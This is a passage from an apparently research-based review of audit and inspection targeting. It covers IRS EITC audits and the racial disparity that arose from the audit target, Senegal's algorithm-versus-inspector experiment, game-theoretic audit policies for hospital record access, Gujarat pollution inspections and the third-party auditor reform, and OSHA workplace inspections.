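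Deterrence alone may not justify random audits. In the company's case, the cheapest policy at g/S = 0.25 audited no unflagged accounts. Random audits are worth their cost because they improve the risk scores and the estimates of how common violations are. They are also easier to justify where violations are common, since a small sample finds many of them. Estimates put improper payments at around 25% of the EITC total, so even a few hundred random audits of claimants are informative, while a company with a 0.2% violation rate among unflagged accounts would need thousands. Even thorough random audits miss some evasion, especially by people with the highest incomes.

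### How the choice of target produced a racial gap

Elzayn and colleagues used both kinds of audit to study whether the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then estimated the gap in audit rates both by weighting each taxpayer's audit status by that probability and by fitting a straight line to the relationship between the probability and the audit rate.

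The first method understates the gap if, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, those who are Black are audited more often. The second overstates it if, among people of the same race, audit rates rise with that estimated probability. To check, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers with North Carolina voter records, which state each person's race. Both conditions held, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

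Under this method, the estimated audit rate for Black taxpayers was 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate for other taxpayers. The lower estimate corresponds to audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and claimants are audited more often, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap. About 70% came from differences among EITC claimants, since the IRS audited about 3.0% of Black claimants and 1.0% of other claimants. The gap was widest for unmarried men with dependents, at more than four percentage points.

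The software did not use race, and the gap remained among claimants who had understated their tax by similar amounts. To find the cause, the researchers used random audits of EITC claimants, for which they knew the true errors, to simulate different ways of choosing 1.45% of returns, the actual audit rate for claimants. Some rules ranked returns by total understated tax, and others only by the amount overclaimed in credits that the government can pay out in cash. The researchers tested both kinds of ranking with the true amounts, which no authority could know in advance, and with a machine-learning model's predictions.

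| Returns ranked by | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average tax understated per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | not simulated |
| Predicted credit overclaims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True credit overclaims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total understatement | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total understatement | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

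Targeting credit overclaims nearly reproduced the actual gap, while targeting total understatement reversed it. The two targets select different people because the largest total errors come from claimants with their own businesses who hide so much income that they appear to qualify for the credit. A claimant who hides $80,000 of business income may owe far more in unpaid tax than the credit was worth, but a score based only on the overclaimed credit leaves out the other unpaid tax. Black claimants were under-represented among those who hid the most business income.

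Credit overclaims more often involve children. Auditors found that 27% of Black claimants had wrongly claimed a dependent, compared with 16% of others. The rules may contribute to this difference, since a parent's unmarried partner often cannot claim the child even when the couple live together and the partner helps support the child. Marriage rates are lower among Black Americans, so this rule affects them more.

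Prediction errors widened the gap further, from 1.08 percentage points when ranking by true overclaims to 1.75 when ranking by predicted overclaims. Birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers were more likely to lack the father's name, which could make a father's legitimate claim harder to verify. The false-flag rate f can therefore be much higher for one group than for the average taxpayer, even if the score leaves out race.

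Changing the target would raise the average cost of an audit by roughly $310, because claimants with substantial business income would go from 3% to 93% of audits. Auditing one of them costs the IRS about $370 in staff time, compared with $23 for other claimants. The average audit would also find about $4,200 more in understated tax. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the IRS could reduce the disparity without giving up efficient detection, but would probably have to audit fewer claimants in the short term.

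A defender of the existing target could reply that staff budgets are fixed. Under the alternative, the same money would pay for only about a tenth as many audits, and the averages in the table suggest that these would find less understated tax in total. However, the returns at the top of the list should yield more than the average, and only about a tenth as many families would have their refunds held up. The simulations also measure only detection and cannot show which target would deter more evasion, because they take the errors on past returns as given.

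Congress does not require the IRS to put credit overclaims first, according to Elzayn and colleagues. The high audit rate for claimants dates from a 1997 agreement between House Republicans and the Clinton administration, which preserved the credit in exchange for stricter enforcement. The researchers report that the IRS has since announced it would study whether it could audit more business income by mail, which would make such audits cheaper, but they describe no new target.

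### Inspectors and an algorithm in Senegal

Unlike the US simulations, which compared scores with each other, an experiment in Senegal compared a score with the inspectors whose judgement it might replace. At the start of the project, Bachas (2018) described the dilemma in *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity*. Inspectors who choose their own cases can use informal knowledge about firms, but they may also misjudge firms, favour some over others or take bribes. Linking records from different sources to assess a firm's risk also takes a lot of effort.

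The tax administration let inspectors choose the firms for half of its annual audit programme and used a transparent risk-scoring algorithm to choose the rest. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports that inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits than the ones they had chosen themselves. The algorithm's audits also detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

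The estimate of detected evasion has changed a lot between versions of the paper. An abstract by Brockmeyer reported that the two halves detected similar amounts and that the algorithm's audits were faster and took less staff time. In another version, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues put the shortfall at 89%. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), who reviewed *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* for the World Bank, reproduced every table and figure in its main section from the original data and code. Their check rules out many computing errors but doesn't show which way of measuring the shortfall is best. The finding that inspectors skipped more of the algorithm's cases has been much more stable, at 17 or 18 percentage points.

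Bachas and colleagues attribute the results to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. They estimate that a machine-learning model would have raised detected evasion only moderately, so a more sophisticated score would not have solved the problem. If a firm's hidden income does not affect its tax and customs records, no score based on those records can detect it, but an inspector may have noticed that the firm's warehouse is busy.

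Skipped audits matter however good the score is. In the company's case, auditing 45% of flags was just enough to deter fraud. If reviewers completed only 80% of the audits on their list, the true audit rate would be 36%, which is too low to deter it. To make up for this, the company would have to put 56% of flags on the list or find out why reviewers skipped some. An auditor should therefore calculate a1 from completed audits. Reviewers may skip a flag because they know it is wrong, which saves time, or to protect a friend, which defeats the policy, so the auditor should also record their reasons.

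Algorithms can do better when the relevant facts are easier to observe. A property's size and location are visible from the street, whereas a firm that evades tax tries to hide the evidence. In *Discretion vs. Algorithms*, another experiment in Senegal, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2023) randomly assigned neighbourhoods to property valuation methods that gave officials more or less discretion, and compared the results with valuations by licensed assessors. In a later version, *Discretion versus algorithms* (2026), they trace the gaps in performance to officials' limited knowledge rather than collusion with owners. They consider algorithms a promising way to expand the tax base.

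A score can also accurately identify cases that officials may not be able to act on. A review by the International Growth Centre (IGC), a research organisation, describes a model in an Indian state that accurately identified ghost firms but did not necessarily lead to more enforcement. Its training labels were only rough proxies for violations that officials could legally act on. A company would face the same problem if it trained its monitor to find unusual accounts but its reviewers could close only accounts that had broken a rule.

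Research on Pakistan is more favourable to machine learning. According to the EU Tax Observatory's *Research roundup*, choosing audits by machine learning generates net revenue of 285,000 rupees per audit, while the actual programme lost 173,000. Targeting long-run deterrence worked better than targeting the immediate revenue from each audit. The Senegal experiment compared the evasion audits detected, so the inspectors' list may have been better at finding evasion but no better at preventing it.

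## Audits of access to hospital records

Unlike a taxpayer, who files one return, a hospital employee can choose which of thousands of patient records to open. That choice determines what kind of flag the access raises, so if a hospital audits one kind of access more often, violations may shift to another.

Hospitals give staff broad access to patient records because care is urgent and hard to predict. Some employees misuse this access to look up a celebrity, a colleague or a relative, so software checks each access against a set of rules and flags the suspicious ones. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that on a working day, staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee open records about 1.8 million times and the software raises more than 30,000 flags. Nearly all of these come from ordinary work, for example when a nurse treats a neighbour.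 At ten minutes a flag, reviewing them all would take more than 600 full-time staff.

### Setting audit probabilities and the penalty together

Blocki and colleagues model the problem as an audit game between a hospital and one employee. The hospital has a list of targets, such as recent accesses to records, and enough time to audit one of them. It announces each target's audit probability and a penalty S for anyone it catches. The employee then chooses the most profitable target. If an access is worth g to the employee when it isn't audited and a smaller amount b when it is, a target with audit probability p is worth p(b − S) + (1 − p)g on average.

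The hospital loses something if an audit finds the violation and more if an outsider, such as a journalist or a government agency, finds it first. It also loses an amount proportional to the penalty, even if it never punishes anyone, because staff who fear harsh penalties may work less well. The model adds the penalty to earlier models of the same kind, in which a defender only decided where to send guards or patrols.

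For each target, the hospital finds the audit probabilities and penalty that minimise its own losses while keeping that target the employee's best choice. The best policy is the solution with the lowest losses. An extra target with no gain and no penalty represents an employee who complies.

Suppose the targets are the records of a celebrity and of the employee's neighbour. The celebrity's record is worth €9,000 to the employee and the neighbour's €1,000, but an employee who is audited gains nothing. A violation involving the celebrity costs the hospital €10,000 if an audit finds it and €40,000 otherwise. For the neighbour, the costs are €2,000 and €8,000. Each €1,000 of penalty costs the hospital another €1,000 in lost morale.

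| What the employee does | Best penalty | Audit probability, celebrity | Audit probability, neighbour | Cost to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the celebrity's record | €0 | 90% | 10% | €13,000 |
| Opens the neighbour's record | €0 | 90% | 10% | €7,400 |
| Opens neither | €3,000 | 75% | 25% | €3,000 |

The hospital should choose the last policy. To make opening a record unprofitable, the hospital must audit it with a probability of at least g/(g + S), which is 75% for the celebrity and 25% for the neighbour when the penalty is €3,000. With a lower penalty, the two required probabilities would add up to more than 100%. In the first two rows, the employee is indifferent between the two records, so the hospital can steer the employee to either one by changing the probabilities slightly.

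If the hospital instead audited both records equally often, it would need a penalty of €9,000. If it always audited the celebrity's record because that violation does more damage, no penalty, however large, would protect the neighbour. If each €1,000 of penalty cost the hospital more than about €2,500, it would do better to set no penalty and accept that the employee will look at the neighbour's record.

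With many targets, the calculation is difficult because the penalty multiplies the audit probabilities. For any given penalty, the hospital can find the best probabilities quickly with linear programming. But the best result may rise and fall several times as the penalty increases, so the hospital could miss the best penalty if it only made adjustments that improved the result. Blocki and colleagues prove that in the best policy, every target except the one the employee chooses gets either no audits or just enough to make the employee indifferent between it and the chosen target. This limits the number of patterns to check, so their algorithm can come as close as desired to the best policy in a reasonable time, even for long lists of targets.

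### Flags that differ in value and volume

A privacy office receives a different number of flags each day rather than a fixed list of targets, and some types of flag are much more common than others. Yan and colleagues studied logs from 28 working days at Vanderbilt in 2017, using four rules that flag an access when the employee shares a surname, department, address or neighbourhood with the patient. Some accesses trigger several rules at once, so there are seven types of flag. Together they produce about 420 flags a day.

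The researchers assumed a gain for each type of violation, a penalty of 15 for anyone caught and a cost of 1 for each attempt. These figures and the average number of flags determine how many reviews would make each type unprofitable.

| Flag | Average per day | Assumed gain | Audit rate needed | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same surname | 183 | 10 | 36% | 66 |
| Same department | 32 | 12 | 41% | 13 |
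| Neighbour | 114 | 12 | 41% | 46 |
| Same surname and address | 15 | 24 | 59% | 9 |
| Same surname, neighbour | 24 | 25 | 60% | 14 |
| Same address, neighbour | 20 | 25 | 60% | 12 |
| Same surname and address, neighbour | 32 | 27 | 62% | 20 |

Same-surname flags involve the smallest gain but need the most reviews, because there are so many of them. An office with time for only 100 reviews a day might therefore start with the most serious types and work down. On an average day it would review all 91 flags in the last four rows and have nine reviews left. If it used those on co-worker flags, an employee could open a neighbour's record with no risk and gain 11.

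The office could instead spread the same 100 reviews so that every type of violation is equally tempting. It would audit about half of the flags in the last row and 14% of the same-surname flags. No violation would then be worth more than about 5.4. The fixed order wastes reviews because auditing every flag of a serious type deters no more than auditing about 60% of them.

Fixed quotas suit only average days, and the number of neighbour flags, for example, often changes by 80 or more from one day to the next. Yan and colleagues therefore combine two rules. The office caps the effort it spends on each type of flag, and each day it draws the order of the types at random, using probabilities chosen in advance. The caps stop a type with many flags from using up all the reviews, and any unused time passes to the next type. Employees may know the caps and the probabilities, but not which type will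 come first that day.

One of the paper's small artificial cases has four types of flag, about 19 flags a day and time for only two daily reviews. The best policy caps each type at one review and chooses among four orders for reviewing the types. Under this policy, the most tempting type gets a review on 64% of days, and the least tempting still gets one on 38%.

Finding the best caps is NP-hard even if the office can use only one order. The researchers therefore start with generous caps and shrink them step by step as long as this reduces the office's losses. In the artificial cases, this method came within 1% of the best policy on average while checking about 2.5% of the possible combinations of caps.

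They tested the policy on the Vanderbilt logs against three simpler ones. One drew the order of types at random without optimising the probabilities, another set the caps at random, and the third started with the most damaging type and reviewed as many of its flags as it could before moving on. The optimised policy had the lowest losses, and starting with the most damaging type tended to do very badly. Results were similar for 1,000 German credit applications.

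In the hospital test, 90 reviews a day were enough to deter every simulated violator, whereas the table above suggests that about 180 would be needed. The test included only 50 employees and 50 patients, so many employees may have had few tempting records to open, which could explain part of the difference. Yan and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose the gains and penalties to compare policies. The ranking of the policies is therefore more informative than the number 90, which a hospital should not use to decide how many reviewers to hire.

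### Training a policy against a simulated attacker

Policies that use random orders and caps are fixed before the day's flags arrive. A more flexible policy would choose flags for review based on which ones are waiting. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, train such a policy against a simulated attacker who knows the policy, the waiting flags and all past reviews, but not which flags the reviewers will pick next.

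Each side starts with a collection of simple policies. One neural network learns the attacker's best reply to the defender's current mix of policies, and another learns the defender's best reply to the attacker's mix. The procedure adds each reply to that side's collection, recalculates the best mix for each side and repeats until neither side gains much from a new reply. In the experiments this took fewer than 15 rounds.

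The researchers tested the method on network attacks and credit card fraud rather than hospital records. For the network test, they ran recorded traffic through a widely used detection program and multiplied the harmless flags by 100 to imitate a larger network. This produced about 92,000 false flags every half hour, while the reviewers could examine at most about 1,500.

The Heartbleed attack in this data shows why it helps to look at the waiting flags. It raises four flags of a type with about 1,600 false flags per period and ten of a type with about 17,400. Reviewers who examine 400 flags of the rarer type have a 68% chance of finding at least one from the attack, compared with 21% if they examine 400 of the more common type. Reviewers who examined flags strictly by the program's built-in priority would miss this difference.

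The trained policy reduced losses by about 50% compared with splitting reviews evenly among the types, and the built-in priorities did worse than the even split. On the card data, the trained policy usually beat the alternatives by at least 25%. One alternative, also based on game theory, ranks the types and limits the reviews of each. In some tests, it did worse than an even split because it planned for one period at a time while the attacker adapted from one period to the next.

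However, the older policy beat the trained one by 8% to 13% against a simpler attacker that greedily chose the most damaging fraud within its budget. A defender who trains only against an expert opponent can therefore do slightly worse against an unsophisticated one. The trained policy was more reliable when the defender misjudged how many attacks the attacker could carry out, with losses rising by about 5% in the network test and less than 10% in the card test.

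### Warning employees before they open a record

Software can also respond to a suspicious request before the employee sees the record. In 2018, Vanderbilt announced that anyone who tried to open the record of a celebrity or other public figure would see a warning and have to give a reason. The employee could still proceed, knowing that the hospital might audit the access later. In *To Warn or Not to Warn*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019) work out when such warnings should appear and how often an audit should follow.

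The payoffs for a same-surname violation show how a warning can deter employees. The employee gains 400 if nobody audits the access and loses 2,000 if somebody does, so violating is not profitable if the chance of an audit is at least one in six. The hospital loses 400 from an unaudited violation and gains 100 from catching one. Suppose the hospital can audit only 10% of same-surname flags.

Without warnings, an employee expects to gain 160 and goes ahead, and the hospital's expected loss is 350. With the same number of audits, the hospital could show a warning for 60% of flagged requests, audit one in six of those and audit none of the rest. Employees who see the warning expect to gain nothing and turn back. Only the other 40% open the record, with no risk of an audit, so the hospital's expected loss falls to 160.

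Five out of six warnings in this example aren't followed by an audit, but they still deter employees, who can't tell which warnings will lead to an audit. Like an announced audit rate, the scheme works only if the hospital keeps its commitment to audit. If it skipped the promised audits, employees would learn to ignore the warnings.

An employee could also keep trying to open a record until no warning appears. To prevent this, the scheme reserves a small part of the review budget, 1% or 5% in the tests, for people who back out after a warning and then try again. An employee could instead wait until late in the day, when the office may have used up its reviews. The software therefore uses the budget more slowly when few further flags are likely.

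Warnings that deter snooping also deter some honest employees. In three months of Vanderbilt's logs, 18.6% of users who saw the hospital's existing warnings turned back. Some may have been snooping, but Yan and colleagues treat the figure as the rate at which warnings deter honest users, since violations are rare. With about 197 same-surname flags a day, the example would produce 118 warnings and stop about 22 employees, some of whom may have needed the record to treat a patient.

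The warnings reduce the hospital's loss by 190 for each attempted violation. If somebody attempts one every day, the scheme is worthwhile as long as the hospital loses less than about 8.7 for each honest employee who turns back. If attempts happen only one day in ten, the limit falls to about 0.9. The model always includes one attacker, so it probably overstates the value of warnings at a hospital where violations are rare.

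The researchers tested the scheme on 15 days of Vanderbilt's logs, using earlier days to predict the number of flags. They compared it with the best policy that recalculated its audit rates as flags arrived but used no warnings.

| Reviews per day | Reduction in expected loss, cheapest case | Reduction in expected loss, costliest case |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16% | 3% |
| 50 | 47% | 31% |
| 70 | 77% | 62% |

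The hospital's loss for each honest employee who turned back ranged from 1 in the lowest-loss case to 10 in the highest. In the highest-loss case, more of the budget was also held back for repeat attempts. The researchers note that there is no good measure of the actual loss from these missed accesses. If the loss is high enough, the best policy shows no warnings. Otherwise, it shows them only for the type of violation that is currently the most tempting, which spares employees whose accesses raise other flags. Training could also reduce the loss by teaching staff that they can safely proceed when they have a legitimate reason.

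### A quick check before the audit

A privacy officer can often learn something about a flagged access without a full audit. For example, if the patient had an appointment with the employee that morning, the access was probably legitimate. *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games*, which Liu and Shen presented at the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, adds an initial check to the audit game. The hospital announces how often it will check each target and how it will use the results. A check is more likely to produce a clue if the employee has violated the rules. The check only determines whether a case gets an audit, unlike a panel of experts who review the same case in turn.

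Suppose an office has 100 flagged accesses, all of them legitimate, and wants any violator to face a 50% chance of an audit. A full audit takes an hour, and a check takes six minutes. A check produces a clue for 80% of violations and 10% of legitimate accesses. Without checks, the office spends 50 hours on audits. It can instead check 62.5% of the accesses and audit only those that produce a clue. The checks then take 6.25 hours and the audits of legitimate accesses another 6.25, for a total of 12.5 hours.

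If a check took half an hour and produced clues for 40% of legitimate accesses, the total would rise to about 56 hours, and the office would do better without checks. In general, this kind of policy saves time if the share of violations that produce a clue exceeds the share of legitimate accesses that do by more than the time for a check divided by the time for an audit.

Finding the best policy is much harder than it looks in this example. The decision to audit one access could depend on the clues from all the others, and the number of possible combinations doubles with each added target, exceeding a quadrillion with 50 targets. Liu and Shen prove that the hospital needs to consider only the clue for the target in question and the clue for the target that the employee will choose. But the remaining problem is non-convex, so a standard method may find a policy that is better than similar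 ones but not the best overall.

They therefore restrict the hospital to independent strategies, in which the decision to audit a target depends only on the clue from that target. The hospital can then always audit when it finds a clue, and only has to decide how often to check each target and how often to audit without a clue. An algorithm can find the best independent strategy by solving a series of convex problems, for which efficient methods exist. Other strategies may do better, but an independent one is easier for a privacy office to follow.

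The best independent strategy doesn't need to check the target that the employee will choose, because the model assumes that the hospital can predict that choice perfectly. Checks are then useful only for saving audits on the other targets. A real privacy office can't predict the choice perfectly, so it would need to check all the tempting targets.

Liu and Shen tested their method on randomly generated games, averaging each result over 100 of them. In one test with 50 targets, the defender had a budget of 5 for audits and only 0.1 for checks, but was still clearly better off with checks when they were cheap and accurate. In another test, the audits saved were worth much more than the checks cost at every level of accuracy they tried, including one where innocent targets were half as likely to produce a clue as guilty ones. In these games, the violator can't tamper with the clues. The case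 for checks would be weaker if an employee could add a false appointment to the calendar before opening a record.

### Evidence from real employees

Several of these tests used real records of staff activity, but none of the papers measured whether a policy reduced violations by real employees.

| Policy | Data | Violators | Measured response of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced audit probabilities and a penalty | None, mathematical analysis | Theoretical | None |
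| Random order with caps | Hospital logs and credit applications | Simulated | None |
| Policy trained against an attacker | Network traffic and card transactions | Simulated | None |
| Optimised warnings | Hospital logs | Simulated | 18.6% turned back at an existing, unoptimised warning |
| Quick check before an audit | Randomly generated games | Simulated | None |

Hospital logs provide realistic numbers of flags, but they can't show how employees would respond to a new policy. The simulated violators know the audit probabilities and always choose the most profitable record. A real employee who is curious about a neighbour may not know which flags the privacy office reviews first, in which case a fixed order would do less harm than in the simulations. Warnings might also work better than predicted, since an on-screen message can discourage someone who never calculated the risk of an audit.

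A hospital could find out by introducing optimised warnings in some randomly chosen departments and keeping its existing system in the others. It should count how many honest employees turn back and ask them whether this delayed patient care. To compare violation rates, it would need to audit random samples of accesses in both groups, as the IRS does with tax returns. Since violations are rare, the trial would probably have to run for a long time or include several hospitals.

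## Factory inspections in Gujarat and the United States

Unlike the hospital studies, research on factories shows how real firms respond to audits, because regulators in India and the United States chose some inspections at random and researchers then measured pollution or injuries.

### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board enforces limits on air and water pollution from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Its inspectors take samples, and its officials can order a plant to close or have its water and electricity cut off. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to double the inspection rate for a treatment group of plants. The experiment assigned the extra inspections at random, so inspectors could not choose which plants received them.

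The experiment began in August 2009 and covered 960 plants, half of them in the treatment group, according to the *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”*. Plants averaged about 2.2 inspections a year across both groups, so a doubling implies roughly 1.5 in the control group and 2.9 in the treatment group. The researchers completed a final survey at 82% of the plants, taking their own pollution readings, which they did not share with the board. Most of the other plants had closed, but closures were no more common in the treatment group.

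| Pollution reading | Share of readings, control | Change when inspections doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Below the legal limit | 61.4% | +3.7 points |
| Below twice the limit | 81.3% | +1.4 points |
| Below five times the limit | 92.8% | +0.3 points |
| Below ten times the limit | 97.5% | 0.0 points |

Doubling inspections reduced violations by about a tenth, an effect only marginally distinguishable from chance. Average pollution fell by about 0.02 standard deviations, which is well within the margin of error. The table shows that a few plants moved from just above the limit to just below it while the heaviest polluters kept polluting as before, which may explain why compliance could rise slightly while pollution barely changed.

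### Why more inspections changed so little

An inspection deters a plant only if it can lead to a penalty, and in Gujarat it rarely did. In 2008, 34% of the plants in the control group had at least one reading above the limit, but the board issued only 7.5 closure orders per 100 plants. Duflo and colleagues found that when officials had to decide on the next step in a case, they took no further action about 70% of the time if the latest reading was more than five times the limit, compared with 85% if it was within the limit.

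Officials did not treat the extra inspections as less serious. They did not know which reports came from plants in the treatment group, and the researchers found no sign that officials followed up on those reports differently.

According to its file, one plant responded only to closure orders. The board inspected it in September 2008, and the plant did nothing. In January the board ordered it to close, and 16 days later the plant installed pollution control equipment. Two more inspections followed without any recorded response. The board issued a second closure order in May, and the plant changed its production process eight days later.

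Evidence from the United States also suggests that penalties reduce violations more than inspections do. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution and found that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds the following year. Other plants responded almost as strongly as the fined plant, which Shimshack and Ward attribute to the regulator's reputation for enforcement. An additional inspection had a much smaller effect than an additional fine, and sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

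Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Air Emissions*, report that emissions fell by an average of 15% after a US Clean Air Act inspection, a larger effect than the Gujarat experiment found. But the US inspections were not randomly assigned. If inspectors tend to visit plants after an unusually dirty period, emissions would probably fall somewhat even without a visit.

The Gujarat plants may also have needed far more inspections than the experiment gave them. In the researchers' model, a plant runs its pollution control equipment if doing so costs less than the penalties it expects to avoid. Those avoided penalties equal the number of inspections the plant expects, multiplied by how much running the equipment reduces the expected penalty at each one. This is the deterrence condition with a number of inspections in place of an audit rate.

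In a hypothetical example, running the equipment costs a plant $6,000 a year, and each inspection of a dirty plant brings an expected penalty of $1,000. A plant then complies only if it expects at least six inspections a year. If a regulator spreads 150 inspections evenly across 100 such plants, none of them comply, and doubling the number to three visits per plant doesn't change that. If it sends all 150 inspections to the same 25 plants, those 25 comply. Doubling an audit rate can therefore have almost no effect when the original rate is far below what deterrence requires.

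### What inspectors' discretion was worth

The board already concentrated its own inspections on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that those plants might receive ten inspections a year, while half of all plants received fewer than one. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the board's own. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections the board chose reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones.

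Part of the advantage is that a dirty plant has more pollution to remove. According to the model, running the equipment cuts a plant's pollution by about half, although the margin of error is wide. A plant at eight times the limit would fall to about four times, and one at 1.5 times the limit to about 0.7. The first plant removes more than five times as much pollution but still breaks the law. A regulator that wants to reduce emissions should therefore visit the first plant, while one judged by the number of compliant plants would prefer the second.

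The board achieved this threefold advantage with very little information. The researchers estimate that it could observe less than 2% of the variation in pollution that remained after accounting for region, the auditor experiment described below and the use of control equipment. But the board knew something that its records did not contain. Control plants whose final readings were at least five times the limit received about 0.7 more inspections in the following year than plants within the limit, although the board never saw those readings. Adjusting for the board's own recent readings barely changed the general relationship between pollution and inspections. The tax inspectors in Senegal, who did better than an algorithm, may have had similar local knowledge.

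The regulator's poor information may be a good reason to concentrate its inspections so heavily. Duflo and colleagues simulated 900 plants to see how the best policy depends on what the regulator can observe. When it could observe only 15% of the variation in pollution, it did best by concentrating on the few plants with the worst signals, because a moderately bad signal was too unreliable to justify many visits. When it could observe 60%, it did better by spreading inspections over more plants, because it could also reach moderately dirty plants that were cheap to clean up.

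The factor of three depends on the setting. It comes from a model rather than a direct comparison, and the estimated effect of control equipment changes considerably if the model assumes the board targets its inspections optimally. The advantage would shrink if inspectors used their discretion to protect firms they favoured.

Kang and Silveira studied US regulators who use their discretion to punish similar water pollution violations differently. They attribute the variation mainly to differences in polluters' compliance costs, and less to regulators' own preferences. They find that uniform punishments would make enforcement more expensive and reduce compliance among the polluters whose violations do the most harm.

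### Auditors who depend on the plants they audit

Some plants in Gujarat must also hire private auditors. According to J-PAL, a research centre that runs field experiments on poverty and public policy, these auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure its pollution and send their results to the plant and the board. Rules meant to keep them honest required accreditation, which they could in principle lose for inaccurate reports, and barred them from other consultancy work for the plants they audited. But the plants chose and paid them, so an auditor who reported a violation could lose a client.

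*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that auditors under this system routinely reported emissions just below the limit when the true figure was usually higher. The researchers changed the system for 233 of the 473 plants subject to audits and left it unchanged for the rest. Over two years, according to the paper's 2012 draft, they assigned auditors to the 233 plants at random, paid the auditors from a central pool and sent people to repeat a random selection of their measurements.

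Auditors in the new system falsely reported far fewer plants as compliant. According to Harvard Business School's summary of the experiment, audits were 80% more likely to be falsely favourable when the factory chose and paid the auditor, which means the reform cut false reports by about 44%. Other accounts give the reduction as 80%.

Either figure would change how many audits are needed. Suppose auditors originally missed 75% of violations, a detection rate d of 25%. A 44% cut in missed violations would raise d to 58%, and an 80% cut would raise it to 85%. If auditors make no false accusations, the original system would need 2.3 times as many audits as the reformed one to deter violations in the first case, and 3.4 times as many in the second. The experiment made each audit more likely to reveal a violation without changing the number of audits that the rules required.

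Duflo and colleagues report that the treated plants also reduced their pollution. The later supplement suggests that much of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters. In its analysis, the auditor reform reduced the share of readings above ten times the limit from about 2.5% to 0.8%, while the share below the limit rose by only 2.9 percentage points. The drop in extreme readings is only marginally statistically significant, and the rise in readings below the limit is not significant. Doubling the inspections left the share of extreme readings unchanged. Plants that received both the extra inspections and the reformed audits complied no more often than plants that received only one, but this comparison is also imprecise.

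Each part of the reform gives auditors a different reason to be accurate. Random assignment stops a plant from rewarding a lenient auditor with repeat business, and payment from a central pool stops it from offering a higher fee. Repeat measurements can expose false reports, so the deterrence condition applies to auditors too. If a false report were worth $500 to an auditor and losing accreditation would cost $10,000, the board would have to detect at least 5% of false reports. Without the $500 gain, even occasional checks would be enough.

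The experiment introduced all three changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. An authority that copied only the central payment might see a much smaller effect. The board adopted the whole package in January 2015. According to the IGC's *Innovative regulations to reduce pollution*, the board's new guidelines assign auditors at random, rule out negotiation over fees, and have independent technical staff check randomly chosen reports. The same conflict of interest arises when an AI developer pays its own auditor.

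### Where a workplace inspection prevents the most injuries

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets and enforces safety rules for about 8 million workplaces but, together with state agencies, can visit less than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). Its Site-Specific Targeting programme concentrated on workplaces whose past injury rate was above a cutoff, according to Li and Singleton's *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (2017). OSHA chose some of these workplaces for inspection at random.

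In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) used this random selection to estimate how an inspection affects injuries. Dangerous workplaces that OSHA didn't select show what would have happened without an inspection, including any fall in injuries that would follow an unusually bad year anyway. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%. A typical workplace in the programme would therefore have had about 27 serious injuries in that period without an inspection.

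Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* gives a lower estimate. Selection for an inspection reduced injuries that kept people off work by 3% over the year of the inspection and the following three years. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the selected workplaces. If selection had no effect on the others, the reduction at the inspected workplaces was about 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. This result falls just short of conventional statistical significance. An agency deciding how many inspectors to hire would reach quite different conclusions from 2.4 prevented injuries per inspection than from 0.8.

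Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to study where OSHA should have sent its inspectors. One rule ranks workplaces by how many injuries they are likely to have, and another by how many injuries an inspection is likely to prevent. The two rankings can differ. Suppose a foundry is expected to have 60 injuries and an inspection would prevent 5% of them, while a warehouse is expected to have 30 and an inspection would prevent 20%. The first rule ranks the foundry higher, but inspecting it would prevent three injuries, while inspecting the warehouse would prevent six.

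Inspecting the workplaces where inspections were predicted to prevent the most injuries could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's actual inspections. If that ratio applied to the average of 2.4 injuries prevented per inspection, each inspection would prevent up to 4.8 on average. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many. The two rules would choose the same workplaces if inspections prevented the same percentage of injuries everywhere, so the similar results suggest that differences in the number of injuries matter more than differences in the percentage prevented.

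Some of the gain over OSHA's programme may come from using the number of injuries instead of the injury rate. A plant with 1,000 workers and five injuries a year per 100 workers has 50 injuries a year, while a workshop with 50 workers and 12 per 100 has six. A cutoff based on the rate would put the workshop first.

Ranking workplaces by predicted injuries is also much easier than ranking them by the predicted effect of an inspection, because an agency needs only records of past injuries and the characteristics of each workplace. To predict the effect of an inspection, it must also have inspected enough workplaces at random to learn which kinds respond. Hanna and Oliva found, for example, that industries with low pollution control costs respond more strongly to inspections. An agency could start by ranking on predicted harm and keep a small random sample to find out whether ranking by effect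 would do better.

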